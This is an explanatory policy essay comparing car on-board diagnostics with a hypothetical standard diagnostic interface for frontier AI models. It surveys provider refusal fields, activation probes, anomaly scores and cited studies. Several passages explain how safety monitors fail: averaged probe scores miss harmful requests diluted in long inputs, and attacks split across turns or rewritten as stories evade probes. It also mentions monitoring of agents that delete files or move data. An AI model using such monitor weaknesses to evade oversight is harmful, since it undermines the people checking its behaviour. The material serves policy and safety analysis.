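# What a mandatory standard diagnostic interface for frontier AI models could expose

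## How car diagnostics became compulsory, and what an AI model emits as it runs

On-board diagnostics (OBD) is a system that checks a car's emission controls, stores faults and reports them through a standard port. Every new passenger car sold in the United States since the 1996 model year has had to include the second generation, OBD II. The port is within reach of the driver's seat, and anybody with a reader can plug it in to find out why the "Check Engine" light is on.

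A diagnostic interface for frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) would apply that arrangement to software. Developers would have to offer a standard way to read certain signals that a model and the software around it produce while running, such as a flag showing that the model declined a request or a score from a detector of dangerous questions. The interface is a hypothetical idea, based on an analogy with car diagnostics. As of early December 2026, no law, bill or paper appears to propose it under this name, though several include something similar to parts of it.

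### From private links to California's first rule

Carmakers built diagnostics before any regulator asked for them. By about 1980 they were putting computers in engines to control the fuel mixture and meet emission limits. A computer that already reads the engine's sensors can also check whether the readings make sense. General Motors put a data link on two Cadillac models in 1980 and on all its US passenger cars a year later. GM called it the assembly line diagnostic link (ALDL) because it also used the link to test finished cars at the end of the line. In the repair shop, the engine computer flashed a dashboard light in a pattern, and the mechanic counted the flashes to get a code.

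ALDL suited GM and its dealers but hardly anyone else. The connector came in several shapes, the meaning of each pin varied by car model, and the data format depended on the particular engine computer, so interpreting the data required a large library of definitions. Other carmakers had their own connectors and codes.

The California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator, made car diagnostics compulsory and gave its reasons in *Resolution 85-27* (1985). Tests of customers' cars had found emissions above the certification standards. Broken components contributed significantly to the excess, and many of these faults went unnoticed because they didn't affect how the car drove or how much fuel it burned. This finding is most of the case for diagnostics, because the owner of a polluting car had no way to know about the fault and no private reason to look for it.

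Starting with the 1988 model year, the rule applied to cars and to light and medium trucks with feedback fuel control and a three-way catalyst, the exhaust device that converts carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides. The engine computer had to monitor the fuel metering, the valve that recirculates exhaust gas, the emission-related sensors that sent it data, and itself. When it found a fault, it had to light a lamp reading "Check Engine" or "Service Engine Soon". Makers that could not redesign their electronics in time could get up to three more years, which is probably why some histories date the requirement to 1991.

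The first rule required only that the car identify the likely faulty area "without the aid of any external device", so the car didn't need a port. GM's flashing light already met this requirement.

In its later *On-Board Diagnostic II (OBD II) Systems Fact Sheet*, the California Air Resources Board names two weaknesses of this first generation, OBD I. The systems monitored only a few components, and makers had not calibrated the monitors to a specific level of emissions. The California Code of Regulations' *Malfunction and Diagnostic System for 1988 and Subsequent Model Year Passenger Cars* did include a link to emissions on paper, since it defines a malfunction as a failure likely to push an average certification car over the emission standards. But the section contains no test by which a maker had to show that its monitor would react at that point. According to a California Air Resources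 Board (1989) summary, staff by then wanted to prevent designs that reported a part only once it was "completely broken" and had long been useless. The definition of failure achieved little without a test to go with it, and the same would presumably be true of AI monitors.

### OBD II and the Clean Air Act

The California Air Resources Board approved the replacement on September 14, 1989, in *Resolution 89-77*. It added monitors for the catalyst, engine misfire (the leading cause of catalyst damage), the fuel-vapor and secondary-air systems, and refrigerant leaks from the air conditioning. Carmakers would have to fit test cars with parts worn to the fault limit and measure the tailpipe emissions. The resolution also standardized the fault codes, the connector and the protocol for downloading data, so that one scan tool, the handheld reader a mechanic plugs in, would work on every car in California.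 The Board looked to the Society of Automotive Engineers for the technical standards and told its staff to consider whatever the society had adopted by September 1991.

Congress followed fourteen months later with the Clean Air Act Amendments of November 15, 1990. The problem it faced was lopsided. In *Control of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles*, the EPA (1995), the federal Environmental Protection Agency, estimated that the 20% of vehicles with serious emission-control faults caused 60% of tailpipe hydrocarbons from cars and light trucks. Stricter standards for new cars would do little about those. So Congress added a subsection on diagnostics to the U.S. Code's *Emission standards for new motor vehicles or new motor vehicle engines*, and 42 U.S.C. 7521(m)(1) requires systems capable of four things:

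- (A) accurately identifying, for the vehicle's useful life, any deterioration or malfunction of emission-related systems that could make the vehicle fail the emission standards, with the catalytic converter and the oxygen sensor as the minimum;
- (B) alerting the owner or operator to the likely need for maintenance or repair;
- (C) storing and retrieving fault codes that the EPA's Administrator specifies;
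- (D) providing access to the stored information in a manner the Administrator specifies.

A separate paragraph requires uniform connectors and unrestricted access through them. Function A is the most important of the four, and it relies on emission standards that already existed, set in grams per mile and backed by an official test. Congress therefore did not have to define a bad car in the diagnostics clause. Nobody has a comparable figure for an AI model, so anyone applying the four functions to one has to supply a figure or do without.

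The word "deterioration" does not quite fit AI models either. Catalysts age with mileage, each at its own rate, but a model's weights (the numbers set by training) stay the same until the developer changes them. The requests it receives, however, can shift from week to week.

The EPA had eighteen months to write its rule and took about twenty-seven, publishing it on February 19, 1993. The rule covered cars starting with the 1994 model year. According to the EPA's *Control of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (1996), it let makers comply through the 1998 model year by meeting California's OBD II requirements, so that they could design one system for the whole country. Nearly all did, and virtually every car sold in the United States now meets California's version.

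After a petition from Ford, the California Air Resources Board gave relief in 1993 to carmakers that had tried in good faith but still could not certify a fully compliant system. Detecting misfire at every engine speed was hard, and drivers could confuse the software by resting a foot on the gas pedal at a traffic light. The EPA accepted the same shortcomings as California, except that it would not excuse a missing catalyst or oxygen-sensor monitor, because the statute required both by the 1996 model year. By then, according to the Board's *Updated Informative Digest of Adopted Action*, OBD II was reliably detecting emission faults on the road in the great majority of cases. It was also cheap, since most of it was new software on a computer the car already had. The federal government estimated that it added an average of $61 to the retail price of a 1996 car.

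### One fault, from sensor to scan tool

*On-Board Diagnostics (OBD) Program Overview* (Lyons, 2015), a set of slides from the California regulator, uses the catalytic converter as its worked example. The converter has one oxygen sensor in front and one behind. The engine computer keeps the fuel mixture swinging slightly between rich (too much fuel) and lean (too much air), and the front sensor's reading follows the swings. A healthy converter stores oxygen in the lean phase and releases it in the rich phase, so the rear sensor's reading stays fairly steady. As the converter ages, it stores less oxygen, and the rear reading begins to swing along with the front one.

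The monitor is a routine that compares the readings from the front and rear sensors. In Lyons's sample specification, it runs once per trip, for twenty seconds, when the engine is turning at 1,000 to 4,000 revolutions per minute, under more than 20% load, with the coolant above 70°C. It does not run if the warning light is already on for certain sensor faults, since a bad sensor would make the comparison useless. If the ratio between the rear and front sensors' periods exceeds 0.75, the computer stores the code P0420 with a "freeze frame", a snapshot of engine readings at that moment. The warning light comes on only after a second detection on a later trip.

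The driver sees "Check Engine" and takes the car to a shop. The mechanic plugs a scan tool into the port, reads P0420, looks at the freeze frame and live values from the two oxygen sensors, and decides whether the converter has failed or something else, such as an exhaust leak, has distorted the sensor readings.

Lyons states that the sensors used in this sequence do not measure emissions directly. The maker had earlier established in the laboratory how sensor readings correlated with tailpipe emissions, and had set the monitor to trip where hydrocarbons or nitrogen oxides would exceed 1.75 times the standard. The light is therefore based on an inference, which is only as good as that laboratory work. This part of the car's design is the most relevant to AI, where nearly every interesting signal is also an inference.

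### What happens between a prompt and an answer

A language model calculates its output from the input text, using weights that stay the same from one request to the next. The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list using the lists of the tokens before it, so "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings".

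These intermediate numbers are called activations. They are specific to one input, and the system discards them when the work is done unless someone arranges to keep them. A model with 100 layers produces a million activations for every token, counting only one list of 10,000 numbers per layer.

After the last layer, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation to pick the next one, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 rounds. Models that "reason" before answering generate a long stretch of working in the same way, and the user may see all of it, a summary or none of it.

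Developers attach monitoring at two kinds of place. A filter works on text. It is usually a separate, smaller model that reads the prompt before the main model gets it, or the answer before the user does, and it can block either one. A probe works on activations. In its simplest form it takes the list of numbers *h* at one layer, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

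score = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Researchers find *w* and *b* by running the model on examples they have already labeled, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fitting the values that best separate the two groups. Running the probe after that adds almost no computation, since the model computes the activations anyway.

A probe works roughly like the catalyst monitor. Both measure an internal quantity as a proxy for what people care about, and both need calibration against known cases. Chemistry supports the catalyst monitor's proxy, because a converter that no longer stores oxygen is losing its ability to clean the exhaust. A probe relies only on the pattern in its training examples, so someone has to test whether that pattern holds for a request unlike any of them.

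A refusal can come from the model or from a filter. The model can write "I can't help with that" as ordinary text, one token at a time, without any component flagging the request. A filter can also cut the model off halfway through a helpful answer. The user sees a refusal in both cases, but the two events happen in different parts of the system and leave different traces.

### Developer, deployer and user

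Most people use a model through an application rather than sending text to it directly. When a traveler asks an airline's chatbot about a lost suitcase, the traveler is the user, the airline that built the chatbot is the deployer, and the company that trained the underlying model is the developer. A developer that runs its own chat app is also the deployer of that app. The airline reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), a documented format in which one computer sends a request to another and gets a structured reply.

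The traveler's question goes to the airline's server, which adds instructions about tone and refund policy and perhaps the traveler's booking. The server sends all of this over the API to the machines that run the model. Filters there may check the input before the model computes an answer, probes may score the model's activations as it runs, and an output filter may check the result. The API returns the answer and a few fields of data, such as the model's name and the reason it stopped writing. The airline chooses which parts to pass on to the traveler.

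The traveler sees only text, while the airline also sees its own additions and the returned fields. Only whoever runs the model can see its activations and the output of any probe that reads them. An agent, a model that carries out a task by calling tools and other software, may repeat this exchange hundreds of times per job, often with several companies' systems involved.

Deployers who must account for their systems already face this problem, because they can log only what a model's API gives them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a compliance guide for hiring software under the EU's AI Act, includes a question on whether a system's logs record each call to an outside AI component, along with the component's output and version, so that an investigator could later reconstruct its part in a decision.

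### The nearest existing rules and proposals

The closest legal duty is in Article 12(1) of that same Act. As quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026), it requires makers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that they can log events automatically throughout their lifetime. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) reads this as requiring logs detailed enough to spot risky situations and reconstruct how the system functioned, and adds that a deployer who finds a serious incident must tell the provider and the authorities. In the car's terms, this covers some of function C. But the duty applies to high-risk uses such as hiring, whether or not they involve a frontier model, and the recruitment guide still needs a question asking each firm whether it has defined a standard log format. California had the same gap in 1988, when it required cars to diagnose faults but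 had no common way to read the results.

Engineers are developing common formats without waiting for a mandate. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a "black-box recorder" for AI agents that captures model and tool calls using the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for software monitoring data. This is probably the closest thing to a shared connector, though it records what passes between components, not what happens inside the model. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) proposes standard evidence files for auditors that a runtime monitor could also use. Its tests cover tabular data and medical-style imaging volumes, and it leaves language models to future work. *AI Risk Manifests* proposes a standard machine-readable description of a model's data sources, energy use and known limitations, which is closer to a new car's window sticker than to its diagnostic port.

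American proposals for frontier models mostly concern tests before release and reports to government. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three bills before Congress that would each set up a new regulator to run evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. An earlier version of one of them, the FRONTIER Act, would have gone a little further toward continuous oversight by requiring the very largest developers to retain a licensed outside body for ongoing assessment, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have developers file confidential quarterly disclosures based on auditable metrics of how far AI has automated their own research, and report material changes within four business days. State law adds incident reporting.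 According to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, California's SB 53 allows fifteen days to report an incident, and New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours once it takes effect at the start of 2027.

The closest match in form is *Standardization hypothesis*, another forum post, which is speculative. It imagines a scandal in 2027 after which 95% of API traffic comes to carry standard fields showing, among other things, what instructions someone added to the prompt and whether the data will be used for training. These fields cover how data is handled and include no output from probes or monitors. *Our Cars Can Talk* (2025) does connect AI with the car's port, but uses the AI to diagnose the car. AI assistants would read OBD data and tell drivers about maintenance.

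### A port in the driveway, a model in a data center

Most frontier models run on their provider's servers, which is the first way they differ from cars. A car's owner has its computer, sensors and diagnostic port, and can read its fault codes without the maker's involvement or knowledge, even if the maker has gone out of business.

Customers of a hosted AI model don't have the machine it runs on, so a diagnostic interface would be another service run by the provider, and every reading would pass through the company it concerns. The provider could change what the interface returns at any time, or return different things to different callers. That is no reason to expect dishonesty, but it does remove a check that car regulators had without special arrangements. Lyons describes agency engineers taking cars already in use, implanting faults and driving them to see whether the right monitor reacts.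 A regulator can do that with any car it can buy or borrow. To implant a fault in a hosted model, it would need the provider's permission or a legal right of entry, and it would have to work on the provider's machines.

Hosting also makes monitoring easier in some ways. Regulators have long discussed "OBD III", in which cars would transmit their fault data by radio instead of waiting for an inspection. Lyons gives a projection for Oregon in which continuous reporting raised the hydrocarbon benefit by 25.8% over testing every two years. OBD III has not gone beyond voluntary pilots, with privacy and start-up costs among the obstacles, and California has adopted no mandatory program. With a hosted model, every request already reaches the provider, which could count alarms across all its customers by the hour and add a new monitor for everyone at once. But the privacy problem is worse than it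 is for cars, because the data are people's conversations rather than vehicle fault data.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are the exception. Whoever runs one has full access to it, as a car owner does to a car, and can attach any probe. They can also remove every monitor the developer installed.

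## Choosing among the signals AI providers already return or log

Anyone drafting a rule for hosted models would probably start with the data that providers already send their customers. API responses include token counts, a model name and an identifier, and they usually include some sign when a safeguard stops an answer. Providing this data requires no new research. But each company designed its fields for its own customers' programs, and the fields' meanings differ between companies.

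### Four ways to report a refusal

Anthropic puts a field called `stop_reason` in every successful response. Its *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven possible values, including `end_turn` when the model finished normally, `max_tokens` when it reached the length limit, and `refusal`. A refusal usually comes with a category and an explanation, but there is no field for severity. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives five categories: cyber, bio, general harms, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and help with developing competing AI models. If a refusal fits none of them, both the category and the explanation are empty.

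The `refusal` value covers blocks by filters, which Anthropic calls safety classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a request that fails input validation returns an error instead, and when the model itself declines, the customer gets ordinary text. A count of `refusal` values therefore misses every request the model itself declined. However, Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* seems to put both filter blocks and the model's own refusals under the `refusal` stop reason, and it lists three categories where the newer page lists five.

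OpenAI uses "refusal" in almost the opposite sense. In OpenAI's *Get a model response*, `refusal` is a type of content that holds the model's own explanation for declining. If a filter cuts off an answer, a different field gives the reason as `content_filter`. A blocked request can also return an error with one of 21 codes, most of which are technical, though one is `bio_policy`. OpenAI has a further code, `cyber_policy`, for customers whose traffic has looked suspicious. If a law required both companies to "report all refusals", Anthropic would count filter blocks and OpenAI would count the model's own refusals, both in good faith.

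Google gives the most detail. Its *GenerateContentResponse* lists 17 reasons why an answer may have ended and eight for blocking a prompt, including `SAFETY`, `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` and `JAILBREAK`. Neither list has a value for the model's own refusal, which presumably comes back as `STOP`, like any finished answer. The filters described in Google's *Safety and content filters* also score text on hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Each category gets a score from 0 to 1 for the probability of harm and another for its severity. In Google's sample of a blocked answer, dangerous content has a probability of 0.95 and a severity of 0.43. However, the filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, and return no scores when off.

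Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and adds its own filters. According to Microsoft's *Default safety policies*, these filters check prompts and answers against a severity threshold for each risk category. If a prompt or answer exceeds a threshold, the customer gets an error naming the category. Customers can change the thresholds.

Suppose one user asks for help making a dangerous virus spread more easily, and a filter blocks the request. A nursing student asks how scientists weakened the virus in a vaccine, and an overcautious model declines in its own words. Going by the documentation, the customer's program would receive roughly this:

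| Service | Harmful request, blocked by a filter | Harmless request, declined by the model | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | `stop_reason: refusal`, category `bio` | Ordinary text, `end_turn` | None |
| OpenAI | Error `bio_policy`, or a cut-off answer with the reason `content_filter` | Content of type `refusal` | None in these fields |
| Google | `SAFETY` plus scores, if the customer has turned the filter on | Ordinary text, `STOP` | Score from 0 to 1, if the filter is on |
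| Microsoft | Error naming the risk category, if one covers the request | No filter error | Sets the blocking threshold |

Filters also make mistakes. Anthropic warns that useful life-sciences work can trigger the `bio` category. If that happened to the nursing student, the response she received would contain the same fields as the one about spreading the virus.

### Why refusal rates do not compare

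In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 requests, a filter would stop 10 and the model would decline another 20 in words. A customer counting Anthropic's `refusal` values gets 1%. A customer who adds up all of OpenAI's fields gets 3%. With Google's default settings, the count could be zero, because the 10 requests reach the model and whatever it writes is returned with `STOP`. A Microsoft customer sees 10 errors, possibly in a different log from the successful responses.

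Anthropic also lets customers retry a refused request automatically on another of its models. In Anthropic's example, Claude Fable 5 declines a request under the `cyber` category, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and the response ends with an ordinary `end_turn`. A marker in the content and a record of each attempt show that the first model declined. For about an hour afterwards, the API may send later turns of the conversation straight to the fallback model, and those turns carry no marker because no model declined them. Someone counting stop reasons could therefore find no refusals in a conversation that a safety classifier had moved to a different model.

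The same prompt may get an answer on one account and an error on another, because the result can also depend on the customer's history. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a process for GPT-5 that returns errors to an organization after its requests repeatedly cross a high-risk threshold, and cuts off access, usually after seven days, if such requests continue. OpenAI can also block a single end user whom the customer has tagged with an identifier. Even with identical fields and settings, biological filters would trigger more often at a provider with many biology laboratories among its customers than at one that mostly serves law firms.

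Programmers who build on several providers have good reason to merge these fields. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has a combined list of stop reasons but still keeps `contentFiltered`, `guardrailIntervened` and `refusal` as separate values. This is weak evidence that the differences are hard to remove by renaming.

The field names also change. Google now recommends a newer interface for all new projects. API Evangelist (2026), a blog that catalogs APIs, reported in June that the older interface was staying available but that new features were going mostly to the newer one, which organizes a response as typed steps such as thoughts and function calls. A statute that named `finishReason` would already be tied to Google's older interface. It would be safer for the law to define a refusal and leave the field names to a standards body, much as California left the car's connector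 to the Society of Automotive Engineers.

### Fifteen of twenty mechanisms are on sale

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveyed what governments could use to oversee models while they run. The paper covers twenty mechanisms: six for monitoring, seven for verifying that the monitoring is true, and seven for enforcement, such as filters and rate limits. Its evidence is the product documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a lighter look at Amazon. Each mechanism gets one of four ratings:

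1. Currently deployable: a major provider has the technical basis in commercial use.
2. Near-term: the basis exists but needs two to three years of integration or scaling.
3. Requires R&D: important parts are missing, and the work might take five to ten years.
4. Speculative: the idea exists only on paper.

Fifteen mechanisms get the top rating, including four of the six for monitoring. The rating covers only the technical basis, so it does not mean a regulator could start using them immediately. Ansari counts the monitoring of a model's written reasoning as deployable because providers show customers some of it, but research has not established that the text reflects how the model reached its answer.

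A second rater independently scored seven of the twenty mechanisms, chosen at random. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two, with the second rater more cautious both times. The paper reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.74. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect, and the weighting penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Without the weighting, kappa is 0.53. Both disputed mechanisms are among the fifteen, so the second rater's scores would reduce that count to thirteen. Seven ratings are too few to settle much, and Ansari doesn't rely on them.

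The readiness holds only when the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability, which is the more serious limit for a mandate. Ansari's deployer is whoever serves the model, often the developer. No mechanism rates as adequate against a state-level deployer with high capability. Today's fields exist because customers want them for billing and debugging, so providers have a reason to get them right. Companies have less reason to be accurate when they report on themselves to a regulator.

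### Counts, versions, tool calls and traces

Token counts would take providers little extra work to report, since they already bill by them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also report separately the tokens a model uses for reasoning before it answers. In a sample from Google's *Gemini Interactions API*, a greeting of 7 tokens leads to 22 tokens of reasoning and a 20-token reply. Ansari expects that providers could comply quickly with a rule requiring such counts. Companies cut text into tokens differently, though, so 1,000 tokens from one model may be more text than 1,000 from another. The count also measures only how much work the model did, not what the work was for. A sudden jump might still show an investigator where to look.

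Every provider here also labels the model. OpenAI returns a name such as `gpt-6.2-astra`, and Google has a `modelVersion` field. The label is only the provider's claim about what ran, and proving it requires attestation, which is evidence signed by the hardware. Google ties its configurable filters to the model version and doesn't update them after release. Anthropic keeps refining its safeguards, but its sample refusal includes only the model name, with no version number for the classifier. Refusals could therefore double overnight while the model name stayed the same. The interface should also report the filter's version, which a rule could easily require.

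For agents, the log of tool calls is probably the most useful existing record. Each entry gives the tool's name, the arguments the model supplied and usually an identifier. OpenAI's record of a model operating a computer includes the coordinates of each mouse click and any pending safety checks. If an agent asks to delete a customer database, the request is in the log whether or not a filter flagged it as dangerous. Someone still has to read the log, and the record of whether the deletion went through is usually in the deployer's own system.

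Response identifiers let an investigator match the deployer's records with the provider's, as long as both still exist. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps its standard ones for 90 days. Some customers have an arrangement with OpenAI under which it retains nothing.

OpenAI already has one signal fairly close to a "Check Engine" light for agents. The system described in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* reviews an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent has misread its instructions, for instance while moving sensitive data or deleting files. The system can stop the conversation, and the API then returns the code `misalignment_policy_violation`. The error may include a broad category, such as unintended data access or destructive activity.

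OpenAI's monitoring coverage depends on how the customer calls the model. Automatic stopping works only when the request uses a feature that lets OpenAI follow the conversation from one call to the next. Other requests through the Responses API can trigger alerts but can't be stopped automatically, and the Chat Completions API has no such monitoring. The review runs while the agent works, so files may already be deleted when the flag appears. OpenAI says that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and that its alerts are not a complete audit history.

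### What the common formats leave open

*NovaFabric* surveys eleven tracing tools and the monitoring services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and finds that they have largely converged on a shared vocabulary, OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI. This should let a deployer record calls to different companies' models in one system. The survey also finds that none of the eleven tools can show whether someone has altered a stored trace. NovaFabric's own recorder captured every expected model and tool call in ten test scenarios, but only about 65% of all the evidence those scenarios called for.

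Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026) specifies that an API response must include an identifier, a status, a model name and a field for why the response was incomplete. A program can then look for this information in one place. But two providers could still use different thresholds for stopping an answer, or disagree on whether a polite "I can't help with that" counts as incomplete.

Working from the auditor's side, *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* proposes adding 16 properties to OSCAL, a format for security checks from the US standards agency NIST. Each check can name a metric, a threshold, the reason for that threshold, and whether a failure should cause a log entry, a warning or a block. In the paper's credit-scoring test, a measure of age disparity was 0.286, below the required 0.50, so the software recorded a failure. An AI fault code could use much of this structure,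 particularly the reason given for each threshold. But the format lets users pick any metric, and the proposed architecture covers evidence from before a product goes on sale, leaving runtime monitoring to other systems.

### Three questions for each signal

A signal is a good candidate for a mandate if providers define it alike, if it costs little to produce, and if it tells the reader something about harm. By those standards the current stock looks like this:

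| Signal | Defined alike? | Cheap? | Informative about harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter block | No | Yes | A little |
| Model's own refusal | No, and often plain text | Only where it has its own field | A little |
| Harm scores | No | Yes, where the filter already runs | Somewhat |
| Token and reasoning counts | Nearly | Yes | Hardly |
| Model label and response identifier | Nearly | Yes | No, but investigators need them |
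| Tool-call log | Similar structure | Cheap to write, costly to store and protect | Yes, once someone reads it |
| Misalignment alert | Only OpenAI's version | No, it needs a second system | Yes, with misses and false alarms |

No signal passes all three tests. Labels, identifiers and token counts could go into a first rule with little argument, because they make everything else traceable. Refusals need two fields instead of one, to record whether the model or a filter stopped the answer and why. The reason matters because some blocks have little to do with public safety. For example, Anthropic's category for help with competing AI models enforces its commercial terms. Anthropic's billing rules also suggest that accuracy varies by category. The company charges for early refusals only in categories where it measures few false positives, which do not include `cyber`.

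Publishing refusal rates as a safety ranking would be a mistake, even if refusals were perfectly defined. A refusal flag appears when a safety control has acted, whereas a car stores a fault code when an emission control stops working. Suppose provider A receives 1,000 harmful requests in a month and blocks 900, while provider B receives 3,000 and also blocks 900. Both report 900 blocks, but A has let 100 requests through and B has let through 2,100. If the model answers the requests that get through, its responses end in `end_turn` or `STOP` like any others, with no flag. To detect these misses, someone would have to send test requests already known to be harmful, or run a detector, such as a probe, that scores every exchange whether or not a filter acted.

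## Judging whether probe outputs and anomaly scores can be standardized

Google and Anthropic already use probes to detect harmful requests. For a diagnostic interface, a probe score of 0.8 would have to mean roughly the same thing on two companies' models. It currently doesn't, because of how engineers make the scores.

### From labeled examples to a probe score

To make a probe, engineers run the model on examples labeled harmful or harmless and record its activations at one layer, often near the middle. A fitting program starts with arbitrary values for the probe's weights *w* and constant *b*, then adjusts them until the harmful examples score close to 1 and the harmless ones close to 0. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model.

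Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, fitted a probe with 3,584 weights to a model with 7 billion parameters, but three weights are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the fitting gives *w* = (2, −1, 0.5) and *b* = −1, and the activations for one token are *h* = (1.2, 0.3, 0.8). Then:

*w*·*h* + *b* = 2×1.2 − 1×0.3 + 0.5×0.8 − 1 = 1.5

score = σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82

A token with activations (0.1, 0.9, 0.4) comes to −1.5, which gives a score of 0.18.

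A request has many tokens, so the engineers also have to decide how to combine the results. Suppose a 15-token request has ten tokens with a value of 1.5 and five with a value of −1.5. The average is 0.5, which gives a score of 0.62. If someone pastes the same ten tokens into a document with 990 harmless ones at −1.5, the average drops to −1.47 and the score to 0.19, although the request is just as harmful. Using the highest token value instead of the average keeps the score at 0.82 regardless of the document's length, but a single odd token in a long harmless document can then set off an alarm. One compromise is to average over short runs of consecutive tokens and use the highest of those averages.

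### From normal examples to an anomaly score

An anomaly score needs no harmful examples. Engineers record the activations for a large set of ordinary requests and calculate their mean μ and their covariance Σ, a table of how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The score for a new case is its distance from the mean, scaled by that variation:

distance = √((*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ))

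If the numbers vary independently, we can calculate the distance by subtracting the mean from each number, dividing by that number's standard deviation (its typical spread), squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root. Suppose the normal mean is (1.0, 0.5, 0.6) and the standard deviations are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The token that the probe scored at 0.82 is then 0.5, −1 and 2 standard deviations from the mean, so its distance is √(0.25 + 1 + 4) ≈ 2.3. If normal activations follow a bell curve, about 15% of ordinary tokens are at least that far from the mean.

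Another token, perhaps from a cooking question in a language that few customers use, has activations (0.6, 1.3, 0.6). Its distance is √(1 + 16 + 0) ≈ 4.1, which fewer than one in a thousand ordinary tokens would reach, but its probe score is only 0.31. An alarm based on distance would block the cooking question and let the harmful request through.

"Normal" also depends on whose requests went into the reference set, so a question about growing viruses could be routine at one provider and strange at another.

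The same problem comes up when the model changes rather than the request. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, applied a general statistical test for change to probe scores before and after model updates. The test flagged most of the updates that had badly disturbed the probe's false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases on which it raises an alarm), but it also flagged nearly half of the updates that had not.

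### What broke when Gemini's inputs grew long

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, using short prompts and multi-turn conversations. They then tested them on inputs unlike the training data, including attack requests placed before, after or in the middle of large amounts of code. The harmless prompts in the long-input test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

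| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights ("attention") | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens (one "MultiMax" version) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The plain average failed as the 1,000-token example would suggest, and the MultiMax probe failed in the opposite direction. The four probes look fairly similar on short attacks, so a company that tested only on those could truthfully report a 10% miss rate for a probe that misses nearly nine in ten long attacks.

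Kramár and colleagues selected the probe in the last row for further work. It still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Training on long inputs also fixed the attention probe's problem but raised the training cost 22-fold.

The cheapest improvement was to send uncertain cases to a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged about 8% of the prompts and the probe handled the rest, the error rate was lower than with either alone, though the error bars were wide. These findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini.

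The error rates also depend on a judgment about how much each kind of mistake matters. The team set each probe's threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm, by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That seems reasonable when attacks are rare, but a company with a different weighting would get different error rates from an identical probe.

### Anthropic's two-stage alarm

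*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system whose design differs at almost every step. Its probe covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It uses activations from all layers instead of one, and it scores the model's answer as well as the user's request, updating a running average with each new token.

A high probe score doesn't block anything by itself. The system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two results before their conversion to a score between 0 and 1:

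final = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Hired testers then spent roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to get past it and found one serious weakness. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% more computation.

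At these rates, a million exchanges would produce about 55,000 probe alarms and 500 final flags. If a law required companies to "report probe alarms", Anthropic would report about 110 times as many events as an otherwise identical company that reported only final decisions. The rule therefore has to specify which stage companies must report.

### Whether activations add much to the text

Mandating probe outputs makes more sense if activations contain information that is hard to get elsewhere. The evidence that they do is weaker than the success of these two systems might suggest.

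Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) used AUROC to compare a probe with output confidence for detecting false answers to 500 trivia questions. Output confidence is the probability the model assigned to the tokens it wrote, which it computes anyway. Confidence did better in the five models with at least 410 million parameters, and the probe did slightly better in the two smaller ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, confidence scored 0.752 and the probe scored 0.671.

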